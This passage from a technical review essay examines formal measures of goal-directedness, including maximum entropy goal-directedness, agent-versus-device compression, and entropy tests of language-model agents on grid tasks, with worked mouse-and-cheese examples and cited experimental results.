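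Here U_t is the utility received at step t, and s′ is the situation that follows. At the last step, only the utility term remains. The logarithm term is a smoothed maximum over the next actions. As β grows, it approaches the ordinary maximum, and the calculation approaches standard planning. The predicted policy chooses each action d with probability proportional to exp(β Q_t(s, d)).

To find the best β, the algorithm compares the expected utility of the observed policy with that of the predicted one, raising β if the observed policy does better and lowering it if it does worse. For the 80% mouse, the predicted expected utility at β = 0 is 0, but the mouse gets 0.6, so β rises. At β = 1 the prediction is 0.76, which is too high, so β falls. It settles at 0.69, where the two utilities match. Predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so any maximum the algorithm finds is the global one.

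An observer who suspects that a system has a goal, but doesn't know which one, can compute MEG over a class of utility functions by taking the highest score in the class. When a neural network represents the class, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along with β. The algorithm may miss the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the class's MEG.

### Why a high score requires low entropy

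The connection with behavioral entropy follows from a standard result called Gibbs' inequality, which states that no prediction of a random event can have a higher average log probability than the event's true distribution. For any predicted policy q,

E_π[−log q] = H(π) + D(π‖q)

where H(π) is the within-situation entropy of the observed policy, summed over its decisions, and D(π‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted policies, averaged over the situations the system encounters. The divergence is never negative. Putting this into the definition of MEG gives

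MEG(π) = Σ_D log|dom(D)| − H(π) − min over q of D(π‖q)

and therefore

MEG(π) ≤ Σ_D log|dom(D)| − H(π)

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the score that depends only on entropy. A system whose within-situation entropy is near the maximum therefore can't score much above zero for any goal. The difference between the bound and the score is the smallest divergence between the observed policy and any maximum entropy policy for the goal, so it measures how much of the policy's regularity the goal doesn't explain.

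The table compares the ceiling with the score for two targets. The lopsided mouse always gets the cheese on the left and gets it 60% of the time on the right. All values are in nats.

| Mouse | Ceiling set by entropy | MEG for getting the cheese | MEG for its own final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
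| Lopsided | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Always goes left | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Low entropy is necessary for a high score but not sufficient. The always-left mouse has the highest possible ceiling on its score, yet it scores 0 for cheese. It gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse does, so the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its moves no better than chance. If the target is instead the mouse's own position, the always-left mouse scores 0.69, because the hypothesis that it wants to be on the left predicts every move. The cheese-seeking mouse scores 0 for this target because it ends up on each side equally often.

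The lopsided mouse is more predictable than the 80% mouse, yet both score 0.19 for cheese. In a Boltzmann policy, log q(d | s) is β times the expected utility of the action, minus a term that depends only on the situation. Its average over the mouse's behavior therefore depends on the mouse's policy only through the policy's expected utility. In a Markov decision process, terms cancel step by step to give the same result. For a known utility function, then, MEG is higher when a policy does unusually well or unusually badly by that function, and further regularity in its behavior does not raise the score.

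### Goals that leave behavior unpredictable

High entropy also doesn't show that a system lacks a goal. If we add two corridors that lead nowhere, the mouse that tosses a coin between two equally short corridors to the cheese still has a within-situation entropy of 0.69 nats, while a mouse that always takes the same good corridor has an entropy of zero. Both always get the cheese. The most random policy that always gets the cheese splits evenly between the two good corridors, so it gives each mouse's choice a probability of one half. MEG therefore gives both mice the same score, log 4 − log 2, or 0.69.

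That's a better result than ranking the mice by entropy would give, but the score is only half the maximum of 1.39. If k of n corridors lead to the cheese, a mouse that never fails scores log(n/k). With nine good corridors out of ten, this is 0.11 nats. The mouse may want the cheese as much as any other, but success in such an easy task is weak evidence of what it wants.

In some games, even a player who is trying hard to win can score zero. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can detect and exploit any pattern, the best policy is to play each move a third of the time, regardless of earlier moves. Its within-situation entropy is log 3, or 1.10 nats, the highest possible with three moves. The entropy ceiling is therefore zero, and the player scores the same as someone who picks moves by rolling a die, no matter what target the observer chooses. The two would behave differently against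 an opponent who played rock too often, because the player trying to win would start playing paper more often.

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues propose that the goal of behavior is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, measured by the entropy of those paths. In their theory, an animal looks for food because food lets it keep moving. MEG could detect the food-seeking, but no utility function over individual paths represents the underlying goal, because entropy is a property of the whole distribution of paths.

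Engineers also train artificial agents to be random on purpose. *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2026) describes maximum entropy reinforcement learning as typically giving an agent extra reward in proportion to an entropy so that it explores more. When the bonus is for the entropy of the agent's actions, the optimal policy is the Boltzmann type that MEG uses for its predictions. An agent with this policy scores exactly at its ceiling. Increasing the bonus lowers that ceiling, even though the agent's task stays the same.

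### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. It receives a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The researchers calculated MEG both for this reward and for a class of utility functions over squares, which they represented with a small neural network.

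The first experiment replaced some of an optimal policy's moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, MEG was 2.4 nats for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the network found. The scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9 at 50%, and to 0.008 and 0.09 at 90%. Both approached zero as the behavior became uniformly random, which the entropy ceiling requires.

The first drop is surprisingly large. A fully optimal policy with a single goal square scored 37.8 for the true reward in the second experiment, so a policy that still makes the best move at least 90% of the time kept only about 6% of that score. This is probably because MEG assumes a particular pattern of mistakes. A Boltzmann policy often makes mistakes that lose little reward and rarely makes ones that lose a lot, while the test policies stepped towards the cliff as readily as anywhere else. A Boltzmann policy would have to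 be far more random overall to lose as much reward as they did. A low score for a known goal can therefore mean that the system's mistakes don't fit the pattern MEG assumes.

The second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to two, three or four. The researchers scored an optimal policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
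|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness towards the true reward falls as the task gets easier because, as with the corridors, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization when more policies do well. The overall trend supports this conclusion, although the score rises slightly from three squares to four. With one square, the neural network's score is lower than the true reward's, which suggests the search missed the best utility function.

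The scores in the last column stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal region. A utility function that rewards only the squares in that part predicts the agent's moves better than the reward for which the agent is optimal. MEG is therefore higher for a narrower goal than for the true one.

### Limits of the score

The choice of target matters most when the target is the system's own output. Suppose someone scores a language model on the text it writes, treating each reply as a single decision among n possible replies. If the target includes both the prompt and the reply, a utility function equal to the log of each reply's probability under the model always fits perfectly. The divergence term is then zero, and the score is log n − H(A|S). If the target is the reply alone, the best score is log n − H(A). In both cases, MEG measures only how low the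 entropy of the replies is.

A program that answers every prompt with the same sentence would get the maximum score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and replies of 100 tokens, that score would be about 1,082 nats. MacDermott and colleagues note that all deterministic policies are maximally goal-directed with respect to their own actions, given flexible enough utility functions. They solve this by using targets, such as the squares in CliffWorld, that exclude the actions, and they mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. A target can also exclude too much, since an agent that follows instructions may look goal-directed only if the target includes the instruction.

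The score also depends on how finely the observer divides up the available actions. If the observer records the perfect mouse as choosing among four directions instead of two, its score rises from 0.69 to 1.39 nats, even though the mouse behaves the same way. A score of 20 in CliffWorld also doesn't show that the agent there is more goal-directed than a mouse that scores 0.69, because a longer task gives more opportunities to collect evidence.

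MEG also depends only on behavior in the situations the system encounters. If the cheese were always on the left, the mouse that always goes left would score 0.69 for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently in the starting situation and so spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest that calculating MEG after deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit the behavior, but leave this to future work.

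Scale is also a practical problem. The algorithm doesn't need an explicit causal diagram, but it must run other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behavior is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a personal laptop and warn that the calculation may be intractable for systems with many variables. There seems to be no published MEG score for a large language model. Arghal and colleagues studied a language-model agent in a grid, but instead of MEG they measured how far its policy was from the optimal one, which requires knowing the goal in advance.

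Related work on language models has mostly used inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward function behind observed behavior. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models trained to avoid toxic language. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that best explains a system's behavior, and it could find one even if no reward explains the behavior well. MEG instead measures how well any goal explains the behavior. MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend MEG beyond behavior by defining utility functions over a neural network's hidden states.

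### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures like MEG cannot be objective. Their first example is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy does equally well at getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

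MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is zero for any utility function that a system's decisions can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest score any behavior could get in that grid, so all behaviors remain equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but it is a weak objection if MEG measures evidence, because a score of zero then means that the behavior provides no evidence of the goal. MEG can't detect the goal of a mouse that wants cheese in an empty grid, but MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goal-directedness.

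Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every policy then has the same expected utility, which is all the proof requires, so the most random policy is the uniform one and MEG is zero. They think the proof may not cover this case, because the mouse makes choices that lead through different states. They are right that the answer depends on the model. If the observer includes the mouse's route in the target, a mouse that always approaches from the left can have positive MEG.

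They also suggest that a different measure might handle such cases. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with the best it could achieve given its capabilities, so 0 means random performance and 1 means full use of its abilities. A mouse with a poor sense of smell that does its best and finds the cheese 80% of the time would score 1 on this measure, but only 0.19 nats on MEG. The measure therefore separates lack of ability from lack of effort. It's less clear that it helps with the black hole, whose best possible performance is the same as random performance.

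Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to tell which description is right.

Varying the situation helps with some of these questions. Suppose there is cheddar on one side and brie on the other, and the mouse always goes to the brie. MEG is 0.69 for getting brie and 0 for getting cheese of any kind, since the mouse would get cheese either way. But if brie is the only cheese the mouse encounters, the two goals get the same score, and more trials won't distinguish them.

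MEG also tends to be higher for goals that are causally closer to the system's decisions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the decisions influence a target only through intermediate variables, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. If the mouse gets the cheese by reaching a certain square, it will score at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese. They consider this an advantage because evidence of a long-term goal should appear early. However, the highest-scoring goal may not be the one the system ultimately pursues.

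One response is to report all the goals that fit instead of only the best one. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) does this for language models by calculating a probability distribution over reward functions. A wide distribution indicates that many different reward functions are consistent with the behavior. Patel and colleagues try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on cases where an inferred reward function is wrong or barely favors one option over another. Both approaches could complement MEG, which returns a single maximum and does not show how many other goals came close.

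The last example adds a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other, and they may be racing for it. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the causal diagram now contains loops, which a causal Bayesian network does not allow, and that solving the situation as a game becomes exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows.

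Part of this problem goes away if the diagram separates the moves in time, so that each mouse responds to what the other did a moment earlier. An observer can then treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment and calculate MEG for the first, but the score holds only for that opponent. A mouse that looks strongly goal-directed against a naive rival might behave quite differently against one that bluffs. The same issue would arise constantly with language-model agents that deal with people and with each other.

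Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues similarly describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Once an observer has stated the variables, the environment and the class of utility functions, the score is fixed and others can check it. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

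## Compression measures that compare a goal with a rule

MEG compares a goal with chance as an explanation of behavior, so a mouse with a smell reflex scores as highly as a mouse that wants the cheese. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead compares a goal with a rule for how the system responds to its inputs. The system counts as an agent if the goal gives a shorter description of its behavior, and as a device if the rule does.

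On this test, Dennett's falling stone is a device. His thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that picked moves for the Go program AlphaGo plays well even as a pure input-output system, without looking ahead. But writing it out as a rule takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line, so Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing it in terms of goals.

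### How the comparison works

A device, in this sense, is a function that takes the history of inputs x and outputs y and gives a probability for each possible next output. The observer doesn't know which device might be at work, and so averages over all the candidates d, giving each a prior weight w:

M_device(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

For agents, the observer takes each candidate utility function u, works out which actions are best for it in the given environment, and assumes that the system takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Averaging over every ε from 0 to 1 gives a prediction π_u, and averaging over the utility functions gives

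M_agent(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Orseau and colleagues give the two averages equal prior probability. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

The negative logarithm of each M is the number of nats needed to encode the behavior under that hypothesis. Subtracting one number from the other gives the log odds.

Suppose the mouse that always goes to the cheese has 100 trials, 50 with the cheese on each side. The observer's devices are tables with one entry for each cheese position, and getting the cheese is the only goal under consideration. The rule requires learning both table entries from the data, which takes ln 51 nats each, or 7.9 nats in total. The goal requires learning only the mouse's competence, which takes ln 101, or 4.6 nats. Both totals are far below the 69.3 nats needed to code the moves as coin tosses. The goal is favored over the rule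 by about 26 to 1 because it has one unknown instead of two.

The goal gives the shorter description because it covers both situations at once. If the 100 trials took place in ten different mazes, ten in each, the table would need an entry for every maze and would take 24.0 nats, while the goal would still take 4.6. This is close to Bennett's idea that a goal has to unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, but here the unity is measured in nats.

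Describing the always-left mouse's moves with a table also takes 7.9 nats. Describing them as cheese-seeking takes 71.4 nats, slightly more than describing them as coin tosses. The cheese hypothesis predicts the moves no better than chance, and the description is lengthened by having to include the mouse's level of competence, estimated at 50%.

These measures still can't distinguish the mouse with the smell reflex from the cheese-seeker, because the two move identically. Both count as agents unless the observer's list of devices includes "turn towards the smell" as a single rule. With that rule on the list, the goal and the rule have descriptions of about the same length, and the observer learns nothing about which is true.

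### Circles, walls and balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. They steered the triangle along various paths and calculated the description length of each path under both hypotheses. Under the device hypothesis, a table determines each move from the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move, though the device may also deviate from the table at random. These inputs have 24 combinations, which allow more than 10¹⁴ possible tables. Under the goal hypothesis, the triangle is trying to reach one of the four balloons.

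| Path | Cost as a device (nats) | Cost as an agent (nats) | Cheaper description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 19.47 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by 25.46 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 6.85 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 11.49 |
| Random movement | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 2.47 |

(For wall-following, Orseau and colleagues also print a log posterior of 17.24, which does not match their own likelihoods. The margin of 25.46 comes from the likelihoods.)

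Encoding the whole path with a rule, as if the agent were a device, takes between 18 and 21 nats for running in circles, following walls and going straight to a balloon. An observer using only this measure could barely tell the three behaviors apart. Encoding the same paths with a goal takes 37, 46 and 11 nats respectively, which separates them easily.

The circle lasts 25 steps. With four moves to choose from, coding every step as random would take 25 ln 4, or 34.7 nats. The goal hypothesis takes more than that, so it does worse than chance on very regular behavior, as it did with the always-left mouse. None of the four balloons explains the circle, so the goal hypothesis spends extra nats on its uncertainty about the goal and about competence without predicting the moves any better. A rule compresses the circle well. If the loop is four moves long, the rule uses only four entries of the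 table, and learning them over 25 steps takes about 18 nats, in line with the reported figure.

On the roundabout route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. Its moves were much less predictable than on the straight route, yet the evidence for a goal is stronger, at about 98,000 to 1 compared with about 940 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. So a system can wander and still be much easier to describe by its destination than by its reactions.

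The random path lasted 100 steps, which a uniform code would need 138.6 nats to encode. Both hypotheses need more than that, and the device hypothesis is favored over the agent hypothesis by about 12 to 1. This is slightly odd, since nothing about the path suggests a rule. Orseau and colleagues assume that every system is either an agent or a device, so the method cannot return "neither". To reach that answer, an observer has to compare the code length under each hypothesis with the length under the uniform code.

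### What the result depends on

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, changed direction before reaching it and went to a different one. Describing this path took 64.5 nats with the triangle treated as a device and 92.1 with it treated as an agent with a single fixed goal, so the device description was much better. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t+1) at step t. The agent description shrank to 30.3 nats, so changing the observer's assumptions about agents turned the same path into overwhelming evidence of an agent.

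The list of goals matters as much. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might be tempted to say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but they reply that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" seems to remove the appearance of agency. The experiment never compared these two descriptions, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. A triangle whose goal was to patrol the edge of the room would also have been classified as a device.

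An observer who considers more goals needs more nats to specify one, so a longer list isn't automatically better. The triangle that goes straight to a balloon has a lead of 6.85 nats with four equally likely goals. If the observer added goals that did not fit the path, the lead would disappear once the list reached about 3,800.

A universal prior removes the need to choose a list of devices, but it also limits how far the agent description can lead. The prior includes every computable device and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. One of these programs is a planner, which takes a goal and computes the best actions for it. Any agent is therefore also a device, whose description needs only the extra bits for the planner. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the agent description can never lead by more than 693 nats, however long the observer watches. With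 narrower lists of devices, the lead can keep growing.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which also penalizes programs for taking a long time to run. This penalizes devices that plan. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for planning, because the observer works out the best actions and that computation isn't counted, so everything may look like an agent. As a possible correction, they propose doubling the length penalty on goals, from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. They ran no experiments with either prior. The description of the Go network as "it wants to win at Go" also leaves out computation, because it is short but predicts moves only for an observer who can work out which moves are good.

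The method still has some use despite these limits. Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge. Many reasonable changes to the priors will not overturn a margin of 19 nats, but adding one well-chosen goal or rule might.

### Comparing policies with random policies

Xu and Rivera replace the list of rules with a random draw. In symbols, their ratio for a policy π is

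G(π) = P(π | draw a reward function, then optimize it) / P(π | draw a policy at random)

An environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ (about a million) deterministic policies. A policy that is best for a thousandth of all reward functions scores about 1,049, and one that is best for hardly any scores close to zero.

Calculating the numerator directly is infeasible, so they trained a classifier. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy and outputs a probability p that a policy came from optimizing a reward, then G is p/(1 − p) by Bayes' rule. A policy with p = 0.9 therefore has a G of 9.

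A reward function that assigns an arbitrary value to every state can be very complicated, so Xu and Rivera also sample sparse ones, which reward only a few states or transitions, and use sparsity as a proxy for simplicity. Comparing sparse with dense rewards gives another version of the score, which measures how simple a policy's goal is, given that the policy optimizes something.

The classifier that looked for policies stuck in one state worked in environments where an agent can always stay put. Classification was harder in environments with randomly generated transition probabilities. When Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for one of these environments, no policy was optimal for more than about three of them. The optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones, which leaves very little for any such ratio to detect. The classifiers also failed to separate sparse from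 dense rewards in these small environments.

They had more success with sparse and dense rewards in Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. They trained 50 policies on each kind of reward, and a graph neural network learned to tell them apart. Then they damaged some of the trained policies by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A measure of goal-directedness should probably fall when this happens, but the ratings hardly moved. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifier was picking up something else, perhaps how often a policy stays where it is. (They also question whether the definition of coherence behind this test suits their purpose.)

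Finally, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies learned from every token and others from a single random token in each text, as an analogue of dense and sparse reward. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could still distinguish the two kinds when the models were fine-tuned on a different set of math problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between. The density of the training signal therefore leaves a detectable trace. It is an assumption that this trace has anything to do with goals, and the classifier was not given any data on the models' behavior.

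Xu and Rivera describe their random policies as a rough approximation to the devices in *Agents and Devices*, but an important difference is that a random draw does not favor simple rules. "Always go left" is as likely as any other table of the same size, however patternless. A simple rule that happens to keep the system moving could therefore get a high score, because the comparison doesn't account for its simplicity.

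### Every policy is optimal for something

MacDermott and colleagues noted that if a utility function can refer to actions, it can make any deterministic policy optimal by rewarding whatever the policy does. A random policy is optimal under a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, because every policy is. Saying that a system maximizes some utility function therefore rules out no behavior.

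In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a sharper result about an observer who knows exactly how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer may attribute to the system any goal and any beliefs about its environment, including false ones, as long as no other behavior would achieve that goal better if those beliefs were true. Some such attribution makes the system's behavior uniquely best, and so fully determines what the system will do, if and only if the system is deterministic.

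The proof in McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, constructs the required environment. At each step, the system has a 3/4 chance of success if it has followed its script so far, and no chance otherwise. A system that follows the script is certain to succeed eventually, while one that departs from it with probability q on the first step has at least a q/4 chance of never succeeding. The script is therefore the only optimal policy. Conversely, a random policy can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, at least one of which must do as well as the mixture.

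A system's behavior has zero entropy, given the full history, exactly when some goal and set of beliefs single out that behavior. A stone, a wall-follower and a program that prints the same sentence forever all meet this condition as easily as a chess player does, so the condition does not distinguish them from the chess player.

The equivalence can fail for systems with limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether any exits have gone by. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The only optimal policy for a driver with no memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at every exit, which produces 0.69 nats of entropy each time.

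McGregor and colleagues think their work calls into question whether Orseau and colleagues' way of separating agents from non-agents can work, even in principle. Every deterministic behavior is optimal for something, so optimal behavior has no special feature that an observer could test for. In the companion paper, they describe this more mildly as a challenge that such an approach would need to overcome.

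The challenge defeats any test that only checks whether a suitable goal exists. It is less of a problem for a comparison of description lengths, because "wants to follow this exact script" takes about as long to state as the script. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank attributions, and they doubt that the scripted goal would ever usefully explain a real system. They are still right that the ranking has to come from the observer's priors.

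Xu and Rivera compare their measure with one by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which builds the ranking into its definition. For a candidate goal, Kosoy's measure takes the length of the shortest policy that achieves the goal at least as well as the system does, and subtracts the length of the goal (including the beliefs that go with it). The score is the largest difference that any goal gives, so a high score requires a short goal that no short policy achieves as well as the system does. A scripted goal gives a difference of about zero because it is as long as the script. The always-left mouse scores about zero because "go left" is as short as any goal it might serve.

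On this measure, a policy that is too easy to compress can't be highly goal-directed. This partly supports the definition in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, under which a short formula counts against agency. However, calculating the measure requires searching over all utility functions and finding the length of the shortest program for each policy, which no algorithm can do in general.

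### Compressing the world instead of the policy

Another way to rule out trivial goals is to forbid utility functions that depend on actions. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assumes a deterministic world where only the final state has value. Suppose a mouse can start in the west room or the east room, and can reach either cheese or water from both. If it goes to the cheese from the west room and to the water from the east room, no preference between cheese and water explains both choices. Only indifference does, but it fits every policy. With goals restricted to final states, a preference therefore can't explain every policy, although the observer still has to decide what counts as a state. If the final state included a record of where the mouse started, a preference could explain both choices.

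Wentworth's equivalence in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* also concerns states of the world. It doesn't limit the length of the policy that produces the outcome. A builder may need a different sequence of movements for every heap of lumber, and a full list of them could be very long even though the description "a house" is short. *Agents and Devices* instead measures how many bits it takes to encode the actions given the inputs. So Wentworth's result can't justify inferring a goal from a compressible record of actions.

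Perfectly optimizing for a goal doesn't guarantee that outcomes become much more predictable. In the comments on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a reader called localdeity imagines a world that takes 100 bits to describe. Someone dislikes a random quarter of its possible states and likes all the others equally. A perfect optimizer of this goal only has to avoid the bad quarter, so describing which good state it reached can still take 99.58 bits. Its outcome entropy could be almost as high as that of a system with no goal.

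Wentworth himself shows how to remove the reduction in entropy. Suppose someone can choose whether a coin or a die determines an outcome. Choosing the coin makes the outcome more predictable. But if both the coin toss and the die roll happen anyway, and the description includes both results, its entropy is 2.48 nats whichever one the person chooses. The goal then shows up only in the divergence term. Whether entropy falls therefore depends on what the observer includes in the description, as with Maxwell's demon.

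### Simplicity and irrationality

All these measures assume something about how competently a system pursues its goal. Orseau and colleagues assume that it usually takes the best action and otherwise errs at random, and MEG assumes that mistakes are rarer the more utility they lose. Real mistakes can be systematic, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that one cannot infer their pattern and the goal together by choosing the simplest combination of the two.

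"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits behavior into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the system's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Without further assumptions, any reward function can be part of such a pair, because a planner can ignore its input and always return π.

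Simplicity is the usual remedy for having too many hypotheses. But Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any deterministic policy and take hardly more space to describe than the policy does:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does
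- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does

They argue that no planner-reward pair that fits the behavior can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, because applying the planner to the reward generates the policy. Each of the three pairs needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. All three are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible pair, as long as the programming language can express those lines briefly.

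For the cheese-seeking mouse, the pairs describe an animal that wants nothing and just moves that way, one that enjoys making those particular moves, and one that hates them and always does what it hates. Orseau and colleagues would call the first a device. The theorem and their universal prior thus lead to the same conclusion, that under a general enough measure of simplicity, a rule is always about as simple as a goal.

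Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that reversing both parts of any pair leaves its length almost unchanged. For example, "wants cheese and is good at getting it" is about as simple as "wants to avoid cheese and is exactly as bad at avoiding it". Neither the behavior nor the principle of simplicity could therefore show whether the system wants cheese or wants to avoid it, whereas MEG ignores the difference between seeking and fleeing by design.

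They also conjecture that the true explanation of human behavior is probably more complex than these degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answer. Their evidence is that human biases are detailed and hard to derive from behavior. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of a shopper's preferences would have to include such effects and classify them as mistakes rather than tastes.

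More observation can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. The observer would need assumptions about what systems tend to want or how they tend to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they think people share many of them when they judge one another. Evidence from inside the system might also help. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behavior alone is an inadequate guide to agency, partly because systems that behave alike can have very different internal mechanisms. An observer who found that the mouse's brain compared possible routes to the cheese would have a reason, unavailable from the mouse's moves alone, to prefer the goal over the rule.

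## Tests of language-model agents that have been given a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone isn't enough to determine a system's goals. Researchers who study language models can partly avoid this problem by writing the goal into the prompt. They still don't know whether the model has adopted the goal, but they know what pursuing it would look like, so they can keep the goal fixed and test what raises or lowers the entropy of the model's behavior. They can also look inside the model for signs of a map or a plan.

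### Entropy on easy and hard grids

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received each grid as text, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position, and instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Each grid had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares to a side and one of six wall densities, ranging from fully open to a maze with no loops. They generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run ended when the model reached the goal or had taken 1.5 times the number of steps needed to reach it.

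The researchers counted the agent's moves from each square it visited, calculated their entropy, and averaged the results over the squares. This average is the within-situation entropy, except that every square has equal weight, however often the agent crossed it. They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the agent's policy was from the best possible one.

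Entropy and divergence both rose as the grids became larger and denser. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the mazes. The prompt set the same goal every time, so a missing goal is a poor explanation for the extra entropy. The measurements may understate the rise in entropy, because a square the agent visits only once counts as having zero entropy, and a wandering agent crosses more such squares.

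An agent can diverge from the optimal policy without making mistakes, simply by being too predictable. If two moves are equally good, the optimal policy used as the reference picks each half the time. An agent that always picks the same one makes no mistakes and has zero entropy, but its divergence is 0.22 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69.

The link between entropy and difficulty also appears outside grids. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching through documents. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions, it was right on 82–87% of questions, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right on 41–65%. But hard questions produce both varied behavior and wrong answers. Among questions that were generally easy for the models, the gap shrank to between −0.5 and 16.5 percentage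 points.

### Token entropy and action entropy

By the end of its reasoning, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to one of the four moves, so reading off these probabilities would have been a poor substitute for the repeated runs that Arghal and colleagues used.

If R is the written reasoning, the within-situation entropy has two parts:

H(A|S) = H(A|S,R) + I(A;R|S)

Counting moves over repeated runs estimates H(A|S), the total entropy of the action given the state. Token probabilities taken after the reasoning measure only H(A|S,R), the uncertainty that remains once the reasoning is fixed. Suppose the model's reasoning on some square favors left in half the runs and up in the other half, and the model always makes the move its reasoning favors. The token entropy is then zero in every run, but the action entropy is 0.69 nats.

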